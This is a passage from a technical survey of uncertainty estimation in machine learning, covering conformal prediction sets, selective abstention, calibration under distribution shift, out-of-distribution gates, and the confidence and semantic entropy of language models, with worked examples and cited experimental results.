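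Jaeger and colleagues found that such rounding affected 82% of CIFAR-10 test images for a Vision Transformer. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the network. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before ranking. Researchers who compare a new score with a rounded top probability may credit the new score with an improvement that extra digits would have provided.

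### Prediction sets on medical images

Better scores rank cases more accurately, but someone still has to decide whether the user receives a refusal or a set of labels in a doubtful case. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that sets are often the worse choice in medicine.

They trained five ResNet-34 networks on photographs of seven skin conditions and five on tissue images with or without tumour. The networks were right 78% of the time on skin and 98% on tissue. They built APS sets using 500 calibration images for skin and 1,000 for tissue, and repeated the calibration ten times for each network.

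On test images from the same sources, average coverage matched the target in both tasks, but coverage differed widely between the skin conditions. Sets for ordinary moles, the most common class, contained the true label more often than the target rate, while sets for every other class, including melanoma, fell short. A clinic would want the reverse, since missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than missing a mole.

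Mehrtens and colleagues trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from two others, where coverage fell below the target. Coverage also fell when they kept the original hospitals but changed the proportions of healthy and tumour images. This second drop occurred because coverage differed between the classes. Suppose sets contain the true label for 95% of moles and 78% of other conditions. Overall coverage is about 90% if moles make up 70% of the cases, but 86.5% if they make up half.

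Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage. Every new hospital would need its own labelled images, and separate guarantees for each disease or patient group would need many more. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a developer with that many labelled images might do better to train the classifier on them.

They also object to treating single-label sets as safe answers, which they had seen in several publications. With two possible labels and a 90% coverage target, these two outcomes both meet the target:

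| Outcome | Single correct label | Both labels | Single wrong label | Accuracy of single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% of cases | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Second | none | 90% | 10% | 0% |

When there are two possible labels and no prediction set is empty, only single-label sets can miss the true label. Their error rate is therefore the overall miss rate divided by the share of cases that get a single-label set. With a 10% miss rate, the error rate is 0.10 / 0.90 = 11% if 90% of cases get a single-label set, and 0.10 / 0.10 = 100% if only 10% do. Conformal prediction controls the miss rate but not the share of single-label sets.

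In the skin experiment, single-label sets contained the true label more often than the overall target required. This came from the network's ability to rank its own answers, which a threshold on its confidence would have used directly. A developer who wants accurate single answers can use a selective classifier with a guaranteed error limit, but a stricter limit needs more calibration data. On the tissue images, Mehrtens and colleagues could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

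Sets are also less useful when the labels lead to only a few different decisions. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, since this distinction matters most for treatment. Most sets then contained conditions of both kinds, so a doctor could not use them to tell whether the condition was benign or malignant.

Some of these objections apply to abstention too. A selective classifier's error limit is also an average, so it can fail for melanoma or for a new hospital. Only two of the objections favour abstention: conformal prediction does not control the accuracy of single answers, and sets carry little information when there are only two useful categories.

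### When a shortlist is more useful than a refusal

Sets are most useful when there are many labels and the user can act on a shortlist. In the ten-case example, a selective classifier with a threshold of 0.9 abstains on cases 6 to 10. The LAC sets for an 80% target contain the first two labels in cases 6 to 9, and in each case one of the two is correct. A doctor with a test that distinguishes those two conditions can proceed without considering the third. Both approaches treat cases 1 to 5 alike, including the confident mistake in case 5.

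The benefit of a set over an abstention grows with the number of labels. In the ImageNet results reported earlier, APS sets with 95% coverage contained four of the thousand labels on average, while a selective classifier with a 5% error limit answered only about half the images. The two experiments used different versions of ResNet-50. A set of four labels is a weaker answer than one label, but someone identifying a bird would probably prefer four candidate species to no answer.

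Conformal sets can also always reach a coverage target with a finite number of calibration cases, because the method can keep adding labels. Abstention may not reach an error limit, because refusing more cases doesn't lower the error rate if the classifier's score carries no information about errors.

The guarantee is weaker for an individual image, and Hofman and colleagues measured by how much. They used microscope images of mouse bone that about 15 people had each sorted into three classes. They treated the share of votes for a label as its true probability. They then built sets with a 90% target and checked whether the labels in each set together received at least 90% of the votes.

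| Score | Overall coverage | Sets with at least 90% of the votes | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 90.0% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
| APS | 89.9% | 78.9% | 1.82 |
| RAPS | 90.4% | 74.5% | 1.49 |

All three scores met the overall coverage target, but about a quarter of the LAC sets fell below it for their own image. APS came closer to the target on individual images but needed larger sets. The same trade-off between small sets and more even coverage appears wherever labels are ambiguous, but most datasets have too few votes per image to measure it.

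### Dropout compared with conformal sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) directly compares dropout and conformal prediction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. It uses two convolutional networks. H-CNN VGG16 sorts items into broad groups and then finer ones, while GoogLeNet passes each image through several filters in parallel.

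H-CNN VGG16 was more accurate than GoogLeNet but markedly overconfident, and GoogLeNet's uncertainty estimates were better calibrated. Ruijs and colleagues conclude that dropout has limits in deep networks that tend to overfit. Conformal prediction consistently met its coverage target, and the paper cites a 2023 study of estimating the direction of incoming signals in which conformal intervals also reached the required coverage but dropout intervals did not.

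Conformal prediction reaches its coverage target by construction and dropout is not designed to, so these results do not show that conformal prediction is the better measure of uncertainty. Ruijs and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. The comparison covers only one fairly easy dataset, so it is weak evidence about which combination would work best elsewhere.

### Abstaining first, then returning a set

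A system can also refuse the hardest cases and return sets for the rest. But choosing which cases to answer can break the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee depends on. This can happen when the developer sets the confidence threshold using only the calibration cases, because those cases influence the threshold and the new case does not.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) solves this by including the new case when setting the threshold, which is possible because a confidence score does not require the true label. If the system must answer at least 80% of cases, it chooses the threshold that accepts 80% of the calibration cases and the new case taken together. Every case affects the threshold in the same way, so the accepted cases remain exchangeable. The system then applies the ordinary conformal method to the accepted calibration cases only.

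The threshold must be recalculated for every new case. A faster version sets it once from the calibration data and instead offers a guarantee that holds with high probability. On two benchmark datasets, both versions met their targets and gave nearly identical results, although the faster one was slightly more conservative.

In the ten-case example, suppose the system accepts only cases 1 to 5 and the target is 80% coverage. With five calibration cases, the threshold is the fifth smallest score, 0.96, so every set contains the first two labels. All five sets contain the true label. Ordinary conformal prediction gave each of these cases one label and missed the true label in case 5. Larger sets for the harder cases made up for that miss in the average coverage, but they can't do so when the guarantee applies to the accepted cases alone.

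The sets grew here because one of only five accepted cases was a confident mistake. Xu and colleagues found much smaller sets in their experiments than with ordinary conformal prediction. We should expect some reduction, because the system no longer has to cover the cases that need the largest sets. A person or another system still has to handle those cases, so a fair comparison has to count that work as well as the size of the remaining sets.

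### Average outcomes and bad outcomes

The choice between probabilities and sets also depends on what the user wants. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) starts from an established result. If the whole list of probabilities is calibrated, a user who wants the best average outcome should act as though it were correct, because no other rule based on the same probabilities does better on average. Chow's rule for abstention is one example, with a fixed penalty for each error and each referral.

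Other users care more about avoiding bad outcomes. They want the decision with the highest value ν that they can secure with a probability of at least 1 − α. In finance, ν is called the value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets contain all the information such a user needs. The user finds the worst result of each action over the labels in the set, then chooses the action whose worst result is best.

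The two kinds of user can make different decisions from the same prediction. Suppose the probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 for case 6 are exact, and a doctor can give a narrow or a broad treatment. The table shows the value of each treatment for each true label.

| Treatment | First label | Second label | Third label | Average value | Worst value in the set of the first two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
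| Narrow | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.50 | 0 |
| Broad | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6.65 | 7 |

The narrow treatment has the better average, so a doctor who wants the best average chooses it. The first two labels together have a 95% probability, so the broad treatment guarantees a value of 7 with at least 90% probability, while the narrow one guarantees nothing above 0. A doctor who wants the best guaranteed result therefore chooses the broad treatment.

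The best sets for this purpose depend on the values of the actions. Adding a label does considerable harm if it changes the worst result and none otherwise. Standard conformal scores such as LAC and APS do not use these values, so their sets may be valid but poorly suited to the decision. Kiyani and colleagues propose Risk-Averse Calibration, which builds sets from the values and keeps a finite-sample guarantee. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, it gave better guaranteed results than existing conformal methods at the same level of risk.

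This criterion also does not account for how bad the excluded outcomes are. If the broad treatment had a value of −100 for a patient with the third condition, its average value would fall to 1.65, but its worst value in the set would still be 7. When a rare outcome is catastrophic, the user needs a much smaller α or a method that weighs the size of the loss. The theory also requires the user to put a value on every combination of action and label, and its guarantee holds only on average over all patients.

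### The methods side by side

The methods differ in what they offer and what they require. The requirements below are in addition to training and running one ordinary network.

| Method | Promise | Main assumption | Data needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Confidence closer to accuracy on average | New cases resemble the calibration data | Calibration data with at least some errors | One fitted number | A confident mistake keeps the same score as similar right answers |
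| Monte Carlo dropout | A warning when passes disagree, with no guarantee | Passes disagree where the network is wrong | None beyond the training data | Often 10 to 100 passes per case | All passes agree on a mistake |
| Deep ensemble | Often better predictions and ranking, with no guarantee | The networks make different mistakes | None beyond the training data | Usually five to ten networks to train and run | The networks share an error |
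| Selective classifier with an error limit | Few errors among the answered cases, with a chosen probability | New cases come from the same distribution | About 300 error-free answers to certify a 1% limit at one fixed threshold | People or other systems must handle the refusals | Very few answers, or more errors in some groups |
| Conformal prediction | Sets contain the true label at a chosen rate on average | Calibration and new cases are exchangeable | Often about 1,000 calibration cases | Users must deal with several labels | Large sets, or low coverage for a rare class |
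| Abstention followed by conformal sets | The chosen coverage among the accepted cases | Exchangeability, with a threshold that treats all cases alike | Enough accepted calibration cases, at least nine for a 90% target | Both refusals and sets to handle | Small sets that hide the cost of the refused cases |

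## When the data change: distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed model rarely receives exactly the kind of data used to calibrate it. A hospital may buy a new scanner, an illness may become more common, or a camera may record an object that fits none of the model's labels. These changes break different assumptions, so a fix for one may not help with another.

### Changed inputs, changed frequencies and new kinds of input

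In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The two-hospital example from the calibration section shows how this alone can make a calibrated score unreliable. With half the patients from each hospital, the corrected scores of 0.80 and 0.60 matched the accuracy. Suppose 80% of patients now come from the second hospital, where the classifier is right in only two of five cases. Average confidence falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, but accuracy falls from 70% to 52%. For a selective classifier that answers cases like 1 to 5, selective risk rises from 20% to 36%. The prediction for each kind of patient has not changed, but temperature scaling and error limits both rely on an average over the calibration data, which no longer describes the patients.

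In label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the cases with each label look the same as before. The model's probabilities are then out of date. Suppose 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 were exact when the three labels made up 70%, 20% and 10% of cases. If the second illness doubles to 40% and the first falls to 50%, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, then rescales them so they add up to 1. This gives 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05. A developer who knows the new frequencies can make this correction without retraining, but during an outbreak nobody may know them yet.

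An input that belongs to none of the known labels is a harder problem. Softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among those labels, so whichever one the network predicts is wrong. A conformal set can't contain the true label either, because it can include only known labels.

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles have no guarantee to lose, but their passes or networks may fail to disagree about new data.

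### Why confidence can rise far from the data

A network can be extremely confident about inputs that are unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this follows from the form of the network. The possible inputs fall into a finite number of regions according to which ReLU units are active, and within each region the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

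Now multiply an input x by a growing factor s. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and later return to it. After a finite number of crossings, it stays in the same region for good. There, the logit for label k is

z_k(sx) = s (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the two highest logits ends up growing in proportion to s, so the top probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two labels have the same v_k in any region, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

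With two labels and a logit gap of 0.5s, for example, confidence is 62% at s = 1, 99.3% at s = 10 and 99.995% at s = 20. A temperature of 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches each confidence level. A selective classifier that ranks inputs by confidence would accept these distant inputs ahead of most ordinary ones.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. But when they forced the scaled noise back into that range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

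They then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the most misleading variants they could find near each one. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, stayed at 0.76. Even after this training, scaling an input far enough produced 99.9% confidence.

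Another remedy is to make only the last layer Bayesian, by keeping a probability distribution over its weights. Gillis and Trappenberg credit a 2020 paper by Kristiadi and colleagues with showing that this fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data. Because the weights are uncertain, the gap between the logits is uncertain too. Suppose the gap in the example is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation both equal to 0.5s. Both grow in proportion to s, so the gap always has an 84% chance of being positive, and the averaged confidence levels off near 84% instead of 100%. This limits overconfidence but does not lower confidence to 50%, which would indicate complete ignorance.

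Distance-aware networks make confidence depend on how far an input lies from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that a network of radial basis functions, whose outputs fade with distance from stored training points, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those points. Newer designs apply this idea to the features a deep network computes. DUQ measures the distance to a central point for each class, and SNGP replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and two similar methods, DUE and DDU, among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and say they need little computation. But distances between features help only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs features that differ from those of the training data. This is worth testing because DDU did poorly on images resembling the training classes in the benchmark reported in the previous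 section.

### Calibration under corruption: the 2019 benchmark

Most shifts are milder than scaling an input to infinity. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts. For images, they applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity, producing 80 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperatures on clean images only. Their ensembles contained ten networks.

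The table shows the median and upper-quartile ECE across the altered test sets. A quarter of those sets had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
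| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on damaged images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply as the damage increased. Its single parameter is fitted to correct overconfidence on clean images and does not change when accuracy falls further. Ensembles performed best under heavy damage. Doubling the width of a single network's layers did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

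The ranking of methods was less clear on other data. Ovadia and colleagues also tested records of advertisement clicks, replacing a growing share of the entries with random ones. Temperature scaling did worse there than no correction, and dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once they had replaced more than 60% of the entries. Applying dropout or variational inference to the last layer alone often did no better than an ordinary network on shifted data. A Bayesian last layer is therefore not always reliable under shift, despite the theoretical results for inputs far from the training data.

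Even the best method, the ensemble, was badly overconfident in a test that mixed DNA from ten known groups of bacteria with DNA from 60 unknown ones. Fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### What pretrained models changed

Most networks in 2019 started from random weights. Developers now often start with a large pretrained model, and results since then have been more mixed.

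Hekler and colleagues found that calibration can improve as images get worse. The newer models in their study were underconfident on clean images, as the calibration section described. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, these models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer models' drop in accuracy offset their underconfidence. For example, suppose a network is right 86% of the time but has an average confidence of 77%. If blurring lowers its accuracy to 77% without changing its confidence, the gap disappears.

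Correcting such a network's confidence on clean data removes this accidental protection. For the model EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied natural shifts instead of artificial damage. They trained 420 models on eight tasks where the test images came from different scanners, hospitals or places, for example. Models fine-tuned from pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Ensembling three models improved calibration further. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging worked better under shift than fitting a single temperature to the average, though the reverse was often true on familiar data.

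Roschewitz and colleagues also found that adding photographs of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, improved single models' calibration under shift, even for medical scans. This sometimes worsened calibration on familiar data, and it often made ensembles worse. They repeatedly found that a method that makes a model cautious enough for shifted data can make it too cautious on familiar data.

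The results for satellite images are much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite data had an average accuracy of 85% and an ECE of 0.034, about the same as encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs.

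At the third level of cloud, average accuracy across the encoders fell from 84% to 34%. The satellite encoders' expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.400, and temperature scaling barely changed it, to 0.403. The encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs had a lower ECE of 0.241. Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud.

Refusing doubtful cases did not help much either. The excess AURC rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud, and the benefit of refusing the least confident 10% of images shrank towards zero as the damage increased. An ensemble of five classifiers only partly reduced the ECE, and for one encoder increased it at the highest level. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

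The satellite encoders' features changed less when cloud covered the image, although they lost as much of the information needed for the task. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this caused the overconfidence, because the classifier's input showed little sign of the loss. The evidence is a correlation, and the Panopticon encoder had stable features but was the least overconfident of those tested.

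These results conflict with those of Roschewitz and colleagues less than they seem to. The satellite ensembles were only last-layer heads on one fixed encoder, so they had the limit described in the section on ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models, often with different designs, and studied natural shifts. Heavy cloud may also hide the scene in the satellite images. If so, low accuracy is unavoidable and only the high confidence is a fault.

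### How rarely anyone measures it

Most developers would not notice such failures because they do not look for them. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers presenting satellite models and found no calibration measurements.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of networks that recognise the standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 19 reported calibration, and 14 reported how well the network could abstain. The median expected calibration error was 0.08 on data like the training data and 0.17 under shift, such as a different make of scanner or stage of pregnancy. In the 27 studies that tested a network at a new centre, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

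The review included only studies that used some method for explaining predictions or estimating uncertainty, so the share of studies that measure calibration is probably lower across the field. The two medians may also come from partly different studies, which makes the doubling a rough guide to what a hospital should expect.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the calibration cases and the new case are no longer exchangeable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data:

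1. For each calibration input x, find the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times as common such an input is in the new data as in the calibration data.
2. Attach this weight to the case's conformal score. Give the new case its own weight too, and place it at an infinitely high score.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

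If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction. The proof is similar, except that given the n + 1 cases without their order, the chance that a particular one is the new case is proportional to its weight instead of the same for all.

In the two-hospital example with a 70% target, the ordinary threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.80. With this threshold, the sets contain the true label in all five cases at the first hospital and three of five at the second. When the second hospital supplies 80% of the patients, coverage drops to 68%. Weighting corrects this by giving each case from the first hospital a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and each case from the second a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. For a new patient from the second hospital, the weights total 11.6. Scores up to 0.80 account for 59% of this total and scores up to 0.90 account for 72%, so the threshold rises to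 0.90. The sets now contain the true label in four of the five cases at the second hospital, and coverage in the new mix is 84%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of values without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true likelihood ratios brought coverage back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from one trial to the next because a few heavily weighted cases had a large influence on the intervals. A common estimate of the effective number of cases, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 7 for the ten cases.

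The user needs to know the likelihood ratio or estimate it well, which usually takes many unlabelled examples of the new data. Estimating it is difficult for images, where the ratio depends on thousands of pixels. The chance of each label for a given input must also stay the same, and the user cannot check this without labels from the new data. The calibration data must also include inputs like the new ones. If the new case carries more than a share α of the total weight, the method returns every label. In the example above, the new patient's share is 1.6 / 11.6, or 14%, so with a 90% target (α = 10%) the method would return every label.

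For label shift, the weights depend on how the frequency of each label has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to a 2021 paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The user has to know or estimate the new frequencies, as with the correction by Bayes' rule.

### Adjusting the error rate after each outcome

Some users learn the true answer soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use these outcomes to correct the sets without estimating how the data have changed. The system keeps a working error rate α_t and updates it after every case:

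α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes undo one miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the next set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it is also the sum of all the past adjustments, the misses cannot drift far from the target. After T cases, the average error rate differs from α by at most

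(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, this is 181 / T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed error rate, coverage for four of them clearly strayed from the 90% target over periods of about two years, including during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed close to the target for all 12.

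Share prices suit this method because the outcome arrives the next day. A hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis, and may never get one for patients who do not return. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so oversized sets in one month can offset a run of misses in another. The user must also choose the step size, γ. With a large γ, the method reacts faster but the set sizes swing, while with a very small one it barely reacts. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the right choice depends on how quickly the best working rate changes, which a user seldom knows in advance. It also says that much of the 2021 theory requires further assumptions that are unrealistic under shift, such as comparing every score with one fixed distribution.

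### How much coverage a shift can cost

A user who has neither likelihood ratios nor prompt outcomes can still ask how bad the damage could be. Barber and colleagues answer this in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for instance giving less weight to older cases. The new case has a weight of 1. If the cases are independent, split conformal prediction with these weights satisfies

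set coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃_i d_i

where w̃_i is the weight of case i divided by the total, including the new case. The term d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of that case's score and the new case's score, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

Suppose half the calibration cases are recent, with a distance of 0.01, and half are old, with a distance of 0.10. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 2 × 0.055, or 11 percentage points, so a 90% target might give only 79%. Ignoring the old cases limits the drop to 2 points but halves the calibration data. A shift reduces coverage only if it changes the scores.

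The bound needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but the user rarely knows the distances in it, and estimating them takes labelled examples of the new data. It is therefore better used as a reason to prefer recent or similar cases than as a figure to promise a patient.

### A separate gate for unfamiliar inputs

None of these repairs adds a label for inputs that fit none of the known ones. A developer can instead put an out-of-distribution detector in front of the classifier to score how unfamiliar each input looks and send those above a threshold to a person. Confidence reflects only which known label fits best, so a separate score for whether any of them fits can catch inputs that confidence misses.

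Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compares several such scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The simplest is 1 minus the top probability, and another is the energy from the conformal section. Others use the network's internal features. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training examples. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average, with more weight on directions in which features normally vary little:

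distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the list of features for the new input, μ is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together.

Ray's own detector, which builds on the Mahalanobis score, had an average AUROC of 0.948 across house numbers, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and pure noise, compared with 0.897 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.883 for a five-network ensemble. However, Ray trained the detector on 5,000 of the house-number images and tested it on others from the same collection, an advantage the other methods did not have. Training the network to pack each class into a tighter cluster improved accuracy but lowered the AUROC to 0.937, so the features that best separate known classes are not necessarily the best for detecting new ones.

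A developer can set the gate's false-alarm rate using familiar data alone, for example by letting through 95% of it. But the developer can't know what share of unfamiliar inputs the gate will stop, because nobody has a sample of everything that might arrive. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, a threshold on the top probability that let through 95% of CIFAR-10 images also let through 78% of house-number images. Their noise training cut this to 12%, but about 71% of CIFAR-100 images passed with or without it.

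False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a gate that stops 88% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the ordinary ones would stop 88 unfamiliar inputs and 495 ordinary ones. Some of the inputs it stops would also be blurred or darker versions of known objects, which the classifier might have labelled correctly.

Deliberate changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice can also make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Testing a rejection rule only on ordinary unfamiliar images does not show whether it would catch these altered inputs.

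If a system applies conformal prediction after the gate, the developer needs to take the same care as when a system abstains before building sets. The developer can set the gate's threshold on data separate from the calibration cases, and pass those cases through the gate too.

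## Language models: stated confidence, sampling and learning to decline

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. At each step, it uses a softmax to give every possible next token a probability. In a multiple-choice test, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D can serve as ordinary confidence scores. But with an open question, the model can word the same answer in many ways, so its output contains no single probability for the answer itself.

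### Many wordings for one answer

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, a model would write "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.2 and "Rome" with 0.1. The most likely reply has a probability of only 0.4, although the model would name Paris 90% of the time.

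A reply's length also distorts its probability. A one-token reply with a probability of 0.9 looks far more certain than a ten-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, because the ten probabilities multiply to about 0.35. Researchers often average the tokens' log-probabilities to remove this effect. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

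Adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer still gives only the rate at which the model would produce that answer, which may be far from the chance that the answer is right. If the training text often repeats a misconception, the model may give it nearly all the probability.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes token probabilities from the confidence a model states in words and from the behavioural cues in its replies. A model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another, so a developer who has checked the token probabilities can't assume that a percentage in the reply is reliable.

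### Stated confidence and self-assessment

The easiest score to obtain is a number that the model writes along with its answer, such as "80% sure". A 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, according to *Not One Belief* (2026). Without such training, stated confidence is often too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone does not consistently fix this, and that results depend on the prompt's wording.

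Stated confidence can be almost uninformative when a language model hasn't been trained to give it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open-weight models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual accuracy. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which stated confidence could outperform token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. Yax and colleagues used fairly small models and asked for the estimate before the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

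A second method measures confidence by a token's probability instead of a number the model writes. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the score, called P(True). For large models, this score was fairly well calibrated on many single-question tasks. *Not One Belief* tested P(True) in conversations, where it still ranked right answers above wrong ones well. It barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, and moved mainly when the dialogue contradicted the answer. Stated confidence did change, but mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the length of the conversation rather than the evidence.

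Developers can also train a model to assess itself. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Farquhar and colleagues tried a simpler version, training a small classifier to make this prediction from the language model's final internal features. The classifier needs training questions with known answers, and its predictions got worse when new questions came from a different dataset.

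### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues proposed measuring uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. Their method needs no labelled answers and has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling, so that the replies can differ. They used ten replies.
2. Group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, made this judgement.
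3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The entropy formula is the same as in the dropout section, except that the probability P(c) of each group c replaces each label's probability. The full version estimates P(c) from the probabilities of the sampled replies in the group. A discrete version uses the group's share of the samples, so it works even when a company does not reveal token probabilities. The two versions performed about equally well.

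One of their examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes replied G12C and sometimes G12D. Suppose ten replies, all worded differently, fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Replies | P(c) | −P(c) log₂ P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (right) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
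| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.295 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If ten differently worded replies to another question all named Portugal, their semantic entropy would be zero. Entropy calculated over the exact wordings would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for both questions, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

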